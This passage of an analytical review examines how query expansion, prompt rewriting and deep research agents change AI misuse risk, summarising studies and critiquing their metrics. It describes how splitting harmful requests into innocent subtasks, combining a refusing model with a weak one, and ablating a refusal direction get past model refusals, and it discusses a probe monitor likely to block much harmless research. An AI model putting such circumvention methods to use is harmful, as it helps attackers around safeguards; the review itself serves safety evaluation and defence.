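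Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reached a similar view. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports its November 24 statement that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The agency said AI had cut attackers' costs and made them faster and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. It blamed widely available attack software that runs on cheap open models or on access from illegal resellers. Developers originally made this software for red teaming, to test defences.

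The NCSC's finding concerns agents that plan and carry out attacks. It contains no evidence that better prompts were responsible, except in the broad sense that agents spare their users from writing detailed instructions. It describes that autumn's attacks and doesn't establish a limit on what models can do. A week later, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation.

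A technique that professionals have used for 20 years can still give uplift to someone who could not previously carry it out. Lower costs also change which attacks are worth attempting. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of bringing in $10,000, or $500 on average. Nobody motivated by money would attempt it at a cost of $800, but if AI cuts the cost to $100, the attack makes an average profit of $400.

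This shows a limit of U, which compares average harm per request. If a layer leaves that average unchanged but makes attacks so easy that people attempt ten times as many, U is zero while total harm grows tenfold. A full estimate would also need the number of attempts, which only companies that can see the traffic have.

### Would attackers miss a built-in layer?

The main objection to worrying about a product's own rewriting layer is that attackers don't need it, because they can ask any free model to improve their prompt and paste in the result. In the earlier notation, their alternative B is about as good as the layer, so V is close to zero however large U is.

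The misuse cases support this objection quite well. The Stop News operators used one company's chatbot to write prompts for another company's video model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such groups may use different AI models at different points in their work. Publicly available attack software now includes many of the planning functions that the espionage group had to build for itself. None of the cases described above depended on a rewriter built into a product.

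Some groups have built layers of their own. In several influence operations that Anthropic describes, operators saved their instructions in files and reused them almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, so the people producing the content did not need to coordinate or even know each other. A French advertising agency used a standard set of instructions to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages across some 70 fake news sites. One skilled person can write such instructions once for everyone else in the operation to use. Switching off a commercial product's rewriter would not have affected these operations.

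People can benefit from a built-in rewriting layer without any skill or any intention of using it. Someone has to know that rewriting helps before they will look for a rewriter, but a layer that is on by default improves the first thing they type. Guru and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an inexperienced user experiments with a coding agent and accidentally ends up with a working exploit that can spread by itself. A traditional risk formula multiplies its factors, so the risk is zero when there is no intent. They add the factors instead, because the agent has still produced something dangerous.

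Their example is invented and concerns a coding agent rather than a prompt rewriter, but it shows why V depends on what people would actually have done, which may be much less than what they could have done. Suppose 1,000 people each send one harmful request to a product whose layer raises average harm from 0.030 to 0.056, as in the earlier invented example. If 100 of them would otherwise have used an equally good rewriter, the layer adds nothing for those 100 and 0.026 for each of the other 900, or 23.4 points in total. If nobody had an alternative, the total would be 26, so substitution removes only a tenth of the uplift.

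If each of the 100 could do 50 times as much damage with the same help, substitution would instead remove about 85% of the uplift. The disagreement therefore depends on who causes the harm. For espionage or weapons, a few determined people probably matter most, and they can find their own tools. For fake pictures of a classmate or a local politician, much of the harm may come from people who act on impulse and would never set up a second model. A built-in layer could matter a good deal for them.

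Company threat reports can't settle this because they mostly cover organised groups that investigators noticed. An impulsive user who typed one bad request and got a surprisingly good result would rarely appear in them. Even if investigators found that user's account, they would need both the original prompt and the rewritten one to see what the layer had added.

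## Query expansion in search

Query expansion changes which documents a search finds, and a language model may then use those documents to write an answer.

Query expansion helps when people search with different words from the ones documents use. Someone with shaky hands might search for "why do my hands shake when I hold a cup", while most medical articles on the problem call it "essential tremor" or "action tremor". A search engine that only matches words would miss many of those articles.

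### From a lay question to expert documents

An older method, pseudo-relevance feedback, takes extra words from the first set of search results. In an invented example, a medical library has 5,000 articles, 40 of them useful to the person with shaky hands, and every search returns 50 results. The software searches with the person's own words and finds 8 of the 40. It then treats the top ten results as relevant, although only six are, and looks for words that are common in those ten but rare in the rest of the library. It adds the best of these, such as "tremor", to the query and searches again, this time finding 22 of the 40.

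If the top ten results had been about business etiquette, the software would have added the wrong words. *Query Expansion by Prompting Large Language Models* (2023) points out that a language model isn't limited to terms that appear in the first results.

*Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced HyDE, a method that searches with a hypothetical answer. A language model writes a passage that answers the question. For the question about shaky hands, it might write that shaking during movement is often essential tremor and that propranolol can reduce it. An encoder, a program that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then converts the passage. The software returns the real documents whose numbers are closest to the passage's.

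| Search in the invented library | Useful articles found, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| The person's own words | 8 (20%) |
| Pseudo-relevance feedback | 22 (55%) |
| HyDE | 32 (80%) |

HyDE can also average several hypothetical passages with the original question. If f is the encoder, q the question and d₁ to d_N the passages, the software searches with

v = [f(q) + f(d₁) + … + f(d_N)] / (N + 1).

The passages may contain mistakes, but the search returns real documents, and Gao and colleagues expect the encoder to filter out most of the false details.

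One test of HyDE used a collection of research papers about COVID-19. Scored from 0 to 100 on finding relevant papers in the first 100 results, the encoder got 17.2 with the plain questions and 41.4 with HyDE. Ordinary keyword search got 49.8, so here HyDE mostly made up for a weak encoder. HyDE beat keyword search on the other five specialised collections tested.

Expansion doesn't always help. A survey, *Large Language Models for Information Retrieval* (2023), reports that it tends to improve weak search systems and harm strong ones. *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (2025) finds that results can get much worse when the model knows little about the subject. An attacker with an obscure goal might therefore get less from expansion than someone with a common medical question.

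### When the query is harmful

The same process could help a malicious novice find expert documents about a dangerous activity.

Depending on the method, the expander might instead refuse, or soften the query into a search for something harmless. Pseudo-relevance feedback in its simplest form only counts words, so it has no way to refuse. HyDE prompts a model to write an answer to the harmful question, which safety training is meant to prevent. If the model does write a good answer, the attacker hardly needs the search. HyDE would therefore give the most uplift when the model answers but gets the details wrong, and the retrieved documents supply the correct ones.

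Some developers design rewriters to soften queries. *IntentionReasoner* (2025) describes one that turns harmful queries into harmless ones or refuses them. A softened query may also change what an agent does next. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), researchers neutralised different parts of harmful requests for 147 behaviours and measured how often agents went on to retrieve a page. Neutralising the requested action changed that rate by 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the level of detail. The edits also changed how natural the requests sounded, so the change in action may not account for all 19 points.

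### Retrievers that find harmful passages

In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) tested whether search systems would find harmful text on request. They had a language model without safety training write one passage for each of 520 malicious queries, then mixed these passages with Wikipedia text. LLM2Vec, one of six retrievers they tested, ranked the matching passage first for 61.35% of the queries, while the older DPR did so for 15.96%. Retrievers that did well on ordinary questions generally did well on malicious ones too.

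The researchers also gave retrieved passages to language models. Given ten passages, Meta's Llama 3 8B produced answers that a safety classifier flagged as harmful for 67.12% of the queries.

Another of their tests comes closer to query expansion. The researchers wrote ten passages for each of 50 malicious queries, along with a more specific query for each passage. When they searched with the specific queries, the matching passage ranked about two places from the top on average. Specific wording evidently helps, but the researchers derived these queries from the passages, whereas a real expander has to predict what useful documents contain.

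None of these tests isolates the effect of expansion, because the researchers never compared a plain query with its expanded version. The collection also removed most of the vocabulary mismatch that expansion is meant to fix, since the model wrote each harmful passage in response to the query and the two probably shared many words. On the real web, a novice's words may overlap much less with those in expert documents.

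### What retrieval does to refusals

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with and without access to search. On one set of harmful requests, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% without search, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with one web agent. Llama 3.2 3B became less safe after retrieving just one document, and retrieving more made only a small further difference.

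They also varied the quality of the searches, which comes closer to testing expansion. They used DSPy, the framework for optimising prompts, to build an agent that wrote better search queries. On a fact-checking test, the share of relevant documents in its top five results rose from 16.8% to 49.7%. Its safety scores stayed about the same or improved slightly.

This is evidence against the idea that better queries automatically lead to more harm. But the agent searched Wikipedia, which contains few detailed instructions for serious crimes, so even a perfect query might have found little that would help an attacker. The researchers also optimised the queries for checking facts rather than for translating a novice's words into expert terms.

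Yu and colleagues also tried softening queries, telling agents to check them for ethical problems, rephrase them neutrally if necessary, and check the final answer. These instructions raised Qwen's refusal rate with Wikipedia from 68% to 84%, still below the 96% without search, but they lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate from 85% to 76%. Because the instructions covered both queries and answers, the results don't isolate the effect of softening the queries.

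In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) told agents which page to read, so the agents didn't have to write search queries. Across eight open models, the attack success rate rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% with one. This isolates the effect of retrieved content, so much of the danger can arise without query expansion.

| What the model read | Average harm (1 to 5) |
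|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 |
| An unrelated page | 1.72 |
| A relevant page opposing the harmful act | 2.25 |
| A relevant page enabling it | 2.91 |

Even warnings and safety advice made the answers more harmful, which is a problem for softening because a search for the dangers of an activity would find many such pages. If softening replaced every enabling page with an opposing one, it would remove about 60% of the increase in harm (0.66 of 1.11 points). Opposing pages had a much smaller effect on most closed models, raising the score by 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude, but by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

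### When the model writes the query

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan et al., 2025) comes closest to comparing a user's own query with one written by a model. It tested models on the 313 forbidden requests from StrongREJECT under three conditions: answering without searching, answering after reading documents found with the user's exact words, and working as agents that decided whether to search and wrote their own queries. The table shows the share of answers that a judge model rated harmful.

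| Model | No search | User's own words | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-NeMo 8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

The agents were no more harmful than the systems that searched with the user's words, and the three Qwen agents were much less harmful. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of query expansion, because the agents could skip the search as well as soften the query. If the 7B agent had searched for only 35% of the requests and copied the user's words each time, its harmful rate would still have been about 27%, assuming those requests were typical.

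Agents that issued unsafe queries also gave harmful answers more often, but this is only a correlation. A model that complies with a harmful request when writing a query is probably also more likely to comply when writing the answer.

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, scored each search query separately from the answer. They studied models trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answering ordinary questions correctly after searching. The models often softened harmful requests; when asked about money laundering, for example, one searched for its legal consequences. But the small Llama model still wrote harmful queries in 57.1% of cases when it searched the web.

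This softening mostly disappeared when the researchers made the models search before they could refuse. The safety score of their queries fell by up to about 69% compared with the same models before reinforcement learning. The training rewarded only correct answers, so the models had no reason to keep softening. Prompt optimisers lose safety in the same way when their score doesn't include it.

The unsafe queries stayed close to what the user had asked. For Qwen, the similarity in meaning between query and request rose from 0.62 to 0.86, where 1 is the closest match. So the models mainly stopped steering away from the request, rather than adding expertise the user lacked. There was some sign of added expertise too, since one model searched separately for different steps of a crime.

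Yang and colleagues' study is the best of these at isolating how models write queries, but it doesn't show whether those queries found more useful documents than the user's own words would have.

### The missing comparison of queries

No published study appears to have run the same harmful requests with and without query expansion while keeping everything else fixed. *LLM2Vec-Gen* (2026) comes close in method. It tests a retriever that represents the answer a model would give instead of the query, and its tests include BehnamGhader and colleagues' malicious queries. But the method changes the retriever itself, so it doesn't test a separate layer that a company could switch off.

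Other tests leave out retrieval by design. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), for example, gives models the documents directly, because a poor retriever could miss an unsafe document and make the model look safer than it is. The same reasoning suggests that a novice's poor query could make a search product look safe until someone adds a query expander.

A direct test would start with requests in the words of real novices. Every condition would use the same document collection, retriever and answering model, with the same number of searches and documents, and the system would always have to search. The researchers would compare three kinds of query:

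- A: the user's own words
- B: an expansion by a model with normal safety training
- C: an expansion by the same model with its refusals removed

If h is the average usefulness of the answers for the harmful goal, the uplift from normal expansion is

U = h(B) − h(A) = [h(C) − h(A)] + [h(B) − h(C)].

The first bracket measures the help from better vocabulary, and the second measures the effect of refusing or softening. If the three averages were 0.20 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.32 for C, vocabulary would add 0.12 and safety training would remove 0.17, so U would be −0.05. Testing only A and B would show a small reduction in harm, but not how dangerous the layer could become if its safety training failed.

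The researchers would also need to record how many relevant documents each query found. Otherwise, a result of zero could mean either that expansion found nothing new or that the answering model refused to use the documents it was given. To avoid building a collection of dangerous documents, they could use harmless specialist questions and instruct the models to refuse them, as *The Jailbreak Tax* did.

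### Information that was already public

One objection is that a search tool only finds documents anyone could already read. An attacker could look up the technical term in an encyclopedia and repeat the search. Modern search engines also expand queries and include AI, so the attacker's best alternative may be nearly as good, in which case V would be close to zero.

The argument that query expansion adds little risk because the documents are already public is good when the attacker needs one easily found fact, but weaker when they need to combine several. Suppose a task requires six documents, and a novice has a 60% chance of finding each one without query expansion and a 90% chance with it. If the searches are independent, expansion raises the chance of finding all six from about 5% to 53%.

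After a search finds documents, someone still has to read them, reject the wrong ones and fit the rest together. Query expansion does none of this, but newer products do much of it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, describe agents that run many searches and combine the results into one report, and note that OpenAI advertises its own as drawing on hundreds of sources. This mainly saves time for an expert, whereas a novice might never have finished the work without such a tool. However, a tidy report can hide mistakes that a novice wouldn't recognise.

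Harmful details in an answer may come from the model's own knowledge rather than the retrieved documents. Nawal and colleagues traced harmful answers that models gave after reading opposing pages, and often found details that were not on the page and had apparently come from the model. In one case, a model that had refused to write a bomb threat wrote a detailed one after reading a fire warden's page about evacuation. The page contained no threat to copy, so we can infer little about how much the model helped from the fact that the page was public.

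## Deep research agents that plan and search

The planner in a deep research agent is a rewriting layer because most of the agent's work follows the planner's instructions rather than the user's own words.

### From one question to a report

Suppose a town councillor asks whether the town should replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The agent's planner breaks the question into topics such as purchase price, winter range, charging sites and grants. For each topic, the agent writes search queries, reads the pages it finds and decides whether to search again. Once it has enough material, it drafts a section, looks for gaps and runs extra searches to fill them. It then joins the sections into one report with sources.

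A single language model can do all these jobs. WebThinker, an open-source agent, gives the model a different role for each one, such as planner, web explorer, research assistant, writing assistant or article editor. The councillor typed one sentence, but the model may work through dozens of smaller tasks that the councillor never sees.

The planner could refuse a harmful question before any searching starts. If it doesn't, the later tasks may each look harmless, so a model working on one of them has little reason to stop.

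### Plain harmful requests inside an agent

In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) sent harmful requests to language models directly and then to the same models inside an agent. Their main test used the 313 plainly worded requests in StrongREJECT, with no attack added. They first posted the paper in October 2025 and have since added newer models.

They measured success in two ways. The keyword measure counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a fixed list of refusals. The other measure asks a judge model whether the response was a refusal. The table shows the results for WebThinker. (WebThinker-32B is a model trained for use in that agent.)

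| Model | Keyword, alone | Keyword, in agent | Judge, alone | Judge, in agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 7% | 49% | 0% | 42% |
| WebThinker-32B | 19% | 52% | 1% | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10% | 55% | 1% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 2% | 73% | 1% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16% | 77% | 1% | 10% |

Success rose for every model on both measures. The size of the increase is much less certain, because the agent with Qwen2.5-72B complied with 77% of requests by one measure and 10% by the other.

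The keyword measure can be wrong in both directions. Its list includes "harm reduction" and "I don't", which could easily appear in a long report that gives the user everything they asked for. A report can avoid the harmful part of a question without using any phrase on the list. On a set of medical questions, the keyword rate for WebThinker-32B fell from 41% for the model alone to 38% in the agent, while the judge's rate rose from 5% to 67%.

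Other papers report the same problem. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) finds that refusal phrases are less reliable for reasoning models, and *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an agent that posted spam and then, in its final message, declined to post it.

The judge's figures are probably better, but they have problems too. Human experts counted 54% of the reports from the agent with QwQ-32B as successes, while the judge counted 36%, so the judge appears to have undercounted harmful reports. By either count, the agent complied far more often than QwQ-32B did alone.

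Results also depend on the agent and the model. In MiroFlow, another open-source agent, the judge-scored rate for QwQ-32B rose from 0% to only 16%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 inside WebThinker, the rate rose from 0% to 10%. Chen and colleagues also tested two ways of deliberately manipulating the agent, which raised many of the scores further.

### A score for harmful detail

Chen and colleagues wanted to measure how useful the reports would be to an attacker, so they designed a score called DeepREJECT:

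score = R × W × (K + F) / 2.

R is 0 for a refusal and 1 for an answer, and W rates the danger of the question from 0 to 5. K rates how much valuable knowledge the answer contains, and F rates how far it fulfils the harmful aim, both from 0 to 1. The highest possible score is 5. QwQ-32B scored 0.01 alone and 2.31 inside WebThinker.

The ordinary StrongREJECT score rose only from 0.00 to 0.08 for the same pair. Chen and colleagues argue that StrongREJECT underrates reports that contain dangerous details without openly endorsing the harm. Their experts gave an average score of 2.12 under the DeepREJECT criteria, close to the automated 2.31. The scores matched less closely on individual reports, with a correlation of 0.647. Chen and colleagues also report 0.98 agreement between the automated and expert scores, which is hard to reconcile with that correlation if both figures describe the same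 reports.

The DeepREJECT scores don't fit well with the judge's results. If the agent answered 42% of the requests and every answer got the full 5 points, the average would be 2.1, below the reported 2.31. GPT-5.4 on its own scored 1.69, even though the judge counted all its responses as refusals. DeepREJECT must therefore either leave refusals out of the average or give points to many responses that the judge counted as refusals. For example, it might give points to a response that declines the harmful part but explains the general subject.

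This matters most for GPT-5.4, whose DeepREJECT score rose from 1.69 to 1.99 inside the agent. The increase is modest, and a response can apparently score well on this scale without giving harmful help.

The 2.31 figure was the highest of eight runs with different settings and random seeds, which averaged 1.95. The increase over the bare model is still very large at 1.95, but smaller comparisons that start from 2.31 are doubtful.

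### Why the model stops refusing

Chen and colleagues tested which part of the agent weakened refusals. They first added a role description to each harmful question, then gave the model tasks derived from the question for that role. The success rate for the plain questions in this test was about 10%.

| Role | Role description plus harmful question | Tasks derived from the question |
|---|---|---|
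| Planner | 13% | 51% |
| Research assistant | 13% | 59% |
| Web explorer | 15% | 58% |
| Writing assistant | 22% | 76% |
| Article editor | 13% | 57% |

Most of the increase came from replacing the question with tasks. Telling the model that it was a planner or an editor made only a small difference.

Some of that increase may be harmless, however. If a user asked how to forge a passport, one derived task might be to summarise the history of passports. The test would still count that harmless summary as a success because the model didn't refuse. The 51% to 76% figures therefore measure how often the model didn't refuse derived tasks, and the share of harmful results could be lower.

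Chen and colleagues also looked inside QwQ-32B with linear probes. As a model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns a flat boundary between two kinds of list, in this case those that lead to refusals and those that don't. For a list x, the distance from the boundary is

d = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖,

where w and b are the numbers the probe has learned. A positive d means the model's internal state looks like the start of a refusal. The refusal probe was right 89% of the time on held-out examples. A second probe, which detected harmful content, was right 91% of the time.

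Plain harmful questions were mostly on the refusal side of the boundary. Adding a role moved them slightly towards the other side, and derived tasks moved them across.

The harmfulness probe's readings were neutral while the agent explored the web, near the boundary for the research assistant's material, and consistently on the harmful side at the writing stage. The refusal probe stayed on the non-refusal side even at the writing stage. So when the agent wrote the report, the model's internal state carried information that the content was harmful, but this no longer led to a refusal.

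A probe can pick up a pattern that has no influence on what the model does. To test for influence, Chen and colleagues subtracted the refusal direction from the model's internal state while it ran and kept everything else the same. The success rate scored by the judge rose from 8% to 32%, so this direction seems to affect refusals.

The link to the agent is less clear. The test reportedly used WebThinker with QwQ-32B on all 313 requests, but elsewhere in the paper that setup has a success rate of 42%, not 8%. The 8% looks more like the rate for QwQ-32B alone. If so, the test would show that weakening the refusal direction makes QwQ-32B comply more, but not that the agent increases compliance in the same way.

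### What each part of the agent adds

Another experiment started with the bare model and added parts of the agent one by one.

| Setup for QwQ-32B | Success rate by the judge | DeepREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 7% | 0.01 |
| With a role | 16% | 1.70 |
| With a role and web access | 19% | 1.99 |
| With a role, web access and long examples | 23% | 1.96 |
| Full WebThinker | 42% | 2.31 |

The last step accounts for 19 of the 35 points. Adding web access or long examples raised the rate by only three or four points, which could be chance with 313 requests. Running the whole process seems to matter more than any single ingredient, but this step adds several things at once, including task splitting, repeated model calls and drafting, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

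The first row gives the judge's rate for QwQ-32B alone as 7%, the same as the keyword rate, but the paper's main results give it as 0%. If somebody copied the keyword figure into this table by mistake, adding a role raised the judge's rate by 16 points rather than 9.

Removing web access from the full agent left the judge's rate about the same but lowered DeepREJECT from 2.31 to 1.71. Chen and colleagues conclude that searching mainly makes the reports richer. That is plausible, but the score without web access is only 0.24 below the eight-run average of 1.95, and the lowest of those runs scored 1.73 with web access.

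*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) gives some evidence that agents don't become less safe simply because they work for a long time and accumulate a lot of text. On AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for agents, a small Llama model's safety rate rose from 35% at the start of a session to 78% after 20 warm-up steps. Most of the other models improved too. The content of the earlier steps therefore probably matters more than their number.

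### Replications with other research agents

*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) independently tested deep research agents. It used 2,400 hazardous questions from 12 fields, including chemistry, medicine and law, plus 600 harmless questions with similar vocabulary. The harm score is the severity of the question multiplied by a rating of the answer, and a refusal scores zero. The rating covers how complete the instructions are and how hard it would be to find and combine the same information from public sources. The measure of that difficulty comes close to V, the comparison with an attacker's best alternative.

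| Model and agent | Refused, alone | Refused, in agent | Harm, alone | Harm, in agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, OpenAI's deep research | 82.2% | 45.0% | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, WebThinker | 53.7% | 12.1% | 1.33 | 2.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1, DeerFlow | 53.7% | 25.8% | 1.33 | 1.63 |
| o3-mini, WebThinker | 73.2% | 41.7% | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| o3-mini, DeerFlow | 73.2% | 34.2% | 0.72 | 1.56 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, WebThinker | 64.9% | 59.2% | 0.98 | 1.12 |
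| Qwen3.5-35B, DeerFlow | 64.9% | 52.5% | 0.98 | 0.66 |

Refusals fell in all seven pairs, and harm rose in six. The exception was Qwen3.5-35B in DeerFlow, probably because it malfunctioned rather than because it was cautious. It refused a larger share of the harmless questions (88.3%) than of the hazardous ones, and its instructions scored close to the minimum for completeness.

Li and colleagues may have tested the agents on only about 120 hazardous questions, because the agents' percentages look like fractions with that denominator. A sample that small would make each refusal rate uncertain by up to about nine percentage points either way, much too little to explain the drop from 82.2% to 45.0%.

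When Li and colleagues left out refusals, average harm was lower for the agent in every pair. It fell from 3.37 to 2.93 for o3, but only from 2.90 to 2.87 for DeepSeek-R1 in WebThinker. The agents did more harm overall because they answered more questions. They may have answered a different mix of questions, so the drop doesn't prove that an agent would give a less harmful answer to the same question. It is still evidence against the idea that planning and searching make each answer much more dangerous.

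Li and colleagues suggest that Google's Gemini Deep Research is different, because its average harm per answer was 29% higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. But the figures for that agent are inconsistent. It refused 63.1% of questions and averaged 3.01 on the rest, which should give an overall score of about 1.11, but the table lists 1.86. Using 1.11 would also reduce the paper's main finding, that deep research agents are 32.3% more harmful than standard models, to about 25%. That comparison uses different sets of models. For the three models tested both alone and in open-source agents, average harm was about 47% higher in the agents.

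Deep research agents seem likely to weaken safety most in models that rely on refusals. GPT-5.4 refused only 18.8% of the hazardous questions when tested alone, but its answers were the least harmful of any standard model's. An agent therefore had few refusals to remove, which may be why GPT-5.4 changed so little in Chen and colleagues' test.

Li and colleagues also compared several harm scores with expert ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, DeepREJECT reached 0.41 to 0.44, StrongREJECT 0.21 to 0.28, and their own score 0.75 to 0.77. Adding safety warnings to harmful answers without changing their content cut StrongREJECT scores by about 54%. These results support Chen and colleagues' criticism of StrongREJECT, but suggest that their replacement, DeepREJECT, is far from reliable.

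### Science agents and newer models

Lee, Sriram and Erichson tested five agents built for chemistry and biology in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026). They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, both directly and through each agent's software. They tried each request three times and counted it as a success if any answer was harmful. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, for plain requests.

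| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of the requests on its own and 72% inside DrugAgent. Inside STELLA, it was as safe as it was on its own. Each request accounts for two percentage points, so most of the small changes in the table come from one or two requests.

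The newest model, GPT-6-Luna, did no worse in any of the agents than on its own. This is a good reason not to apply the figures for QwQ-32B to current models, although a test of one model on 50 chemistry requests can't settle the question. The result also held only for plain requests. Under an attack that adapted to the model's answers, GPT-6-Luna's rate rose from 2% on its own to between 8% and 30% across the agents.

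Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge the answers, and no chemist checked whether the harmful ones were correct. The researchers also don't know which parts of the agents caused the changes.

Gringras (2026) found much smaller effects in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a larger study with 60,112 scored responses from six models. Two common agent designs each lowered average safety scores by 0.8 percentage points. A third design, which splits a question among several workers and then combines their answers, lowered them by 7.3 points. The splitting often removed the multiple-choice options, so the workers were answering a different question from the one on the test.

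These tests measured bias, truthfulness, flattery and unnecessary refusals, not compliance with harmful requests, so they don't contradict Chen and colleagues. They do show how a planner can lose part of a question when it divides the work. In a harmful request, the lost part might be the evidence of intent. Gringras also found that scoring refusals by keyword would have changed four of five findings, sometimes reversing them.

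### Agents that use browsers and computers

Some agents act on websites instead of writing reports. Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in tests for *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* that a browser agent followed 46.6% of malicious requests, while the same kind of model followed none as a chatbot.

Chiang and colleagues include among the possible causes a step that closely resembles a prompt improver. Before acting, many browser agents use a language model to rephrase the user's goal or break it into parts. The researchers saw cases where this step made a harmful goal sound milder or added details the user had not supplied. The agent then put the new version into its system prompt, and models have had little safety training with harmful requests there.

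Other parts of the agent may matter as much. A browser agent chooses one click or keystroke at a time, and few clicks look harmful by themselves. It can also try again after a refusal. Some of the 46.6% may come from the test itself, because an agent that notices it is on a mock website might take fewer precautions. Outsiders can't always check commercial products for these problems. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no published safety evaluations specific to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent.

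In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one model plans and another carries out the steps. Their 300 tasks begin with innocent instructions, and the danger appears only during the work, for example in a document that contains passwords. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of the tasks when it worked alone, and in 92.7% when GPT-5 planned and Claude carried out the subtasks.

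The rate was still about 91% when Claude did both jobs, so using a different model as planner wasn't the main problem. Ding and colleagues found that Claude could not infer the user's original goal from the list of subtasks, which would make it harder to notice that something was wrong. However, the two-part system could take up to 25 steps, while Claude working alone had at most 15. The extra steps gave the system more chances to finish a harmful task, so splitting the work may not account for the whole increase.

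The result shows that dividing a task can hide a danger even when nobody is trying to. It doesn't measure uplift to attackers, because these users asked for nothing harmful.

### Safe models in combination

A planner inside a product divides a task among copies of one model, or among models that one company has chosen. An attacker can also divide the work among separate products. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) argue in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that testing each model alone therefore misses part of the risk.

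The argument depends on two ways a model can be safe. A strong model may refuse harmful requests, and a weak model may be unable to do difficult work. Many harmful projects combine difficult parts that are harmless on their own with harmful parts that are easy. The strong model will do the difficult parts, and the weak model will do the harmful ones. Better refusal training would not solve the problem, because the strong model never produces anything harmful.

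In one experiment, Jones and colleagues asked models for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never produced it alone, and the open model Llama 2 70B alone succeeded at most 3.3% of the time, but the two together succeeded 42.7% of the time.

That pair makes the effect look larger than it would be for many attackers. Another open model, Mixtral 8x7B, succeeded 25.3% of the time without help, and the best combination of any two models reached 49.7%. An attacker free to choose among the tested models would therefore have gained 24 points rather than 39. The models are also old, and GPT-4 rather than a security expert judged the code.

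The result still matters for U and V. A test that measures harm from the strong model with and without a layer could give a U of zero, because the model's outputs are harmless either way and lead to harm only after the attacker takes them elsewhere. If a layer makes the strong model better at the innocent parts, it could help an attacker without changing the results of a test of that product alone.

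The operator of a deep research agent has the original question and can compare each subtask and the final report with it. In Jones and colleagues' scenario, by contrast, the company behind the strong model receives only innocent requests. The espionage campaign that used Claude Code also relied on small tasks that revealed little about their purpose.

### Stopping an agent partway

Chen and colleagues turned their harmfulness probe into a monitor for WebThinker. At the end of each stage, the probe scores the text the agent has produced. If enough stages look harmful, the monitor stops the agent, discards the unfinished report and returns a refusal with a safer suggestion. Because several stages must look harmful, one odd web page won't end the job.

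| Test set and measure | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, keyword | 49% | 5% |
| StrongREJECT, judge | 42% | 5% |
| JailbreakBench, keyword | 12% | 2% |
| JailbreakBench, judge | 35% | 4% |

These reductions are large, but the probes' training data included prompts from both test sets. The monitor might do worse on harmful requests unlike those it was trained on. It also needs access to the model's internal states, so developers who use a model only through another company's API couldn't install it.

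Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor may stop harmless research too, but they don't measure how often. Because harmful requests are rare, it could stop many more harmless reports than harmful ones. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and the monitor stops 90% of those along with 2% of the harmless ones. It would stop 90 harmful reports and 1,998 harmless ones, or about 22 harmless reports for each harmful one. Legitimate researchers in medicine or security would probably lose more reports than most people.

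*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports results for both harmful and harmless tasks. GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful tasks when they ran as agents with no safety step. After the researchers added a step for thinking about safety and made refusal an available action, the agents refused more than 90% of harmful tasks and still completed 93% (GPT-4o) and 99% (GPT-5) of harmless ones. Some agents may therefore comply partly because their software gives them no proper way to decline.

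Training can also make search agents safer. Zhan and colleagues, whose search agents were often more harmful than their underlying models, trained a small Qwen agent with rewards for correct answers, safe and helpful responses, and safe search queries. This agent gave harmful answers to 0.2% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 36.3% for an agent trained only to answer correctly. Both agents answered 54.9% of a set of trivia questions correctly.

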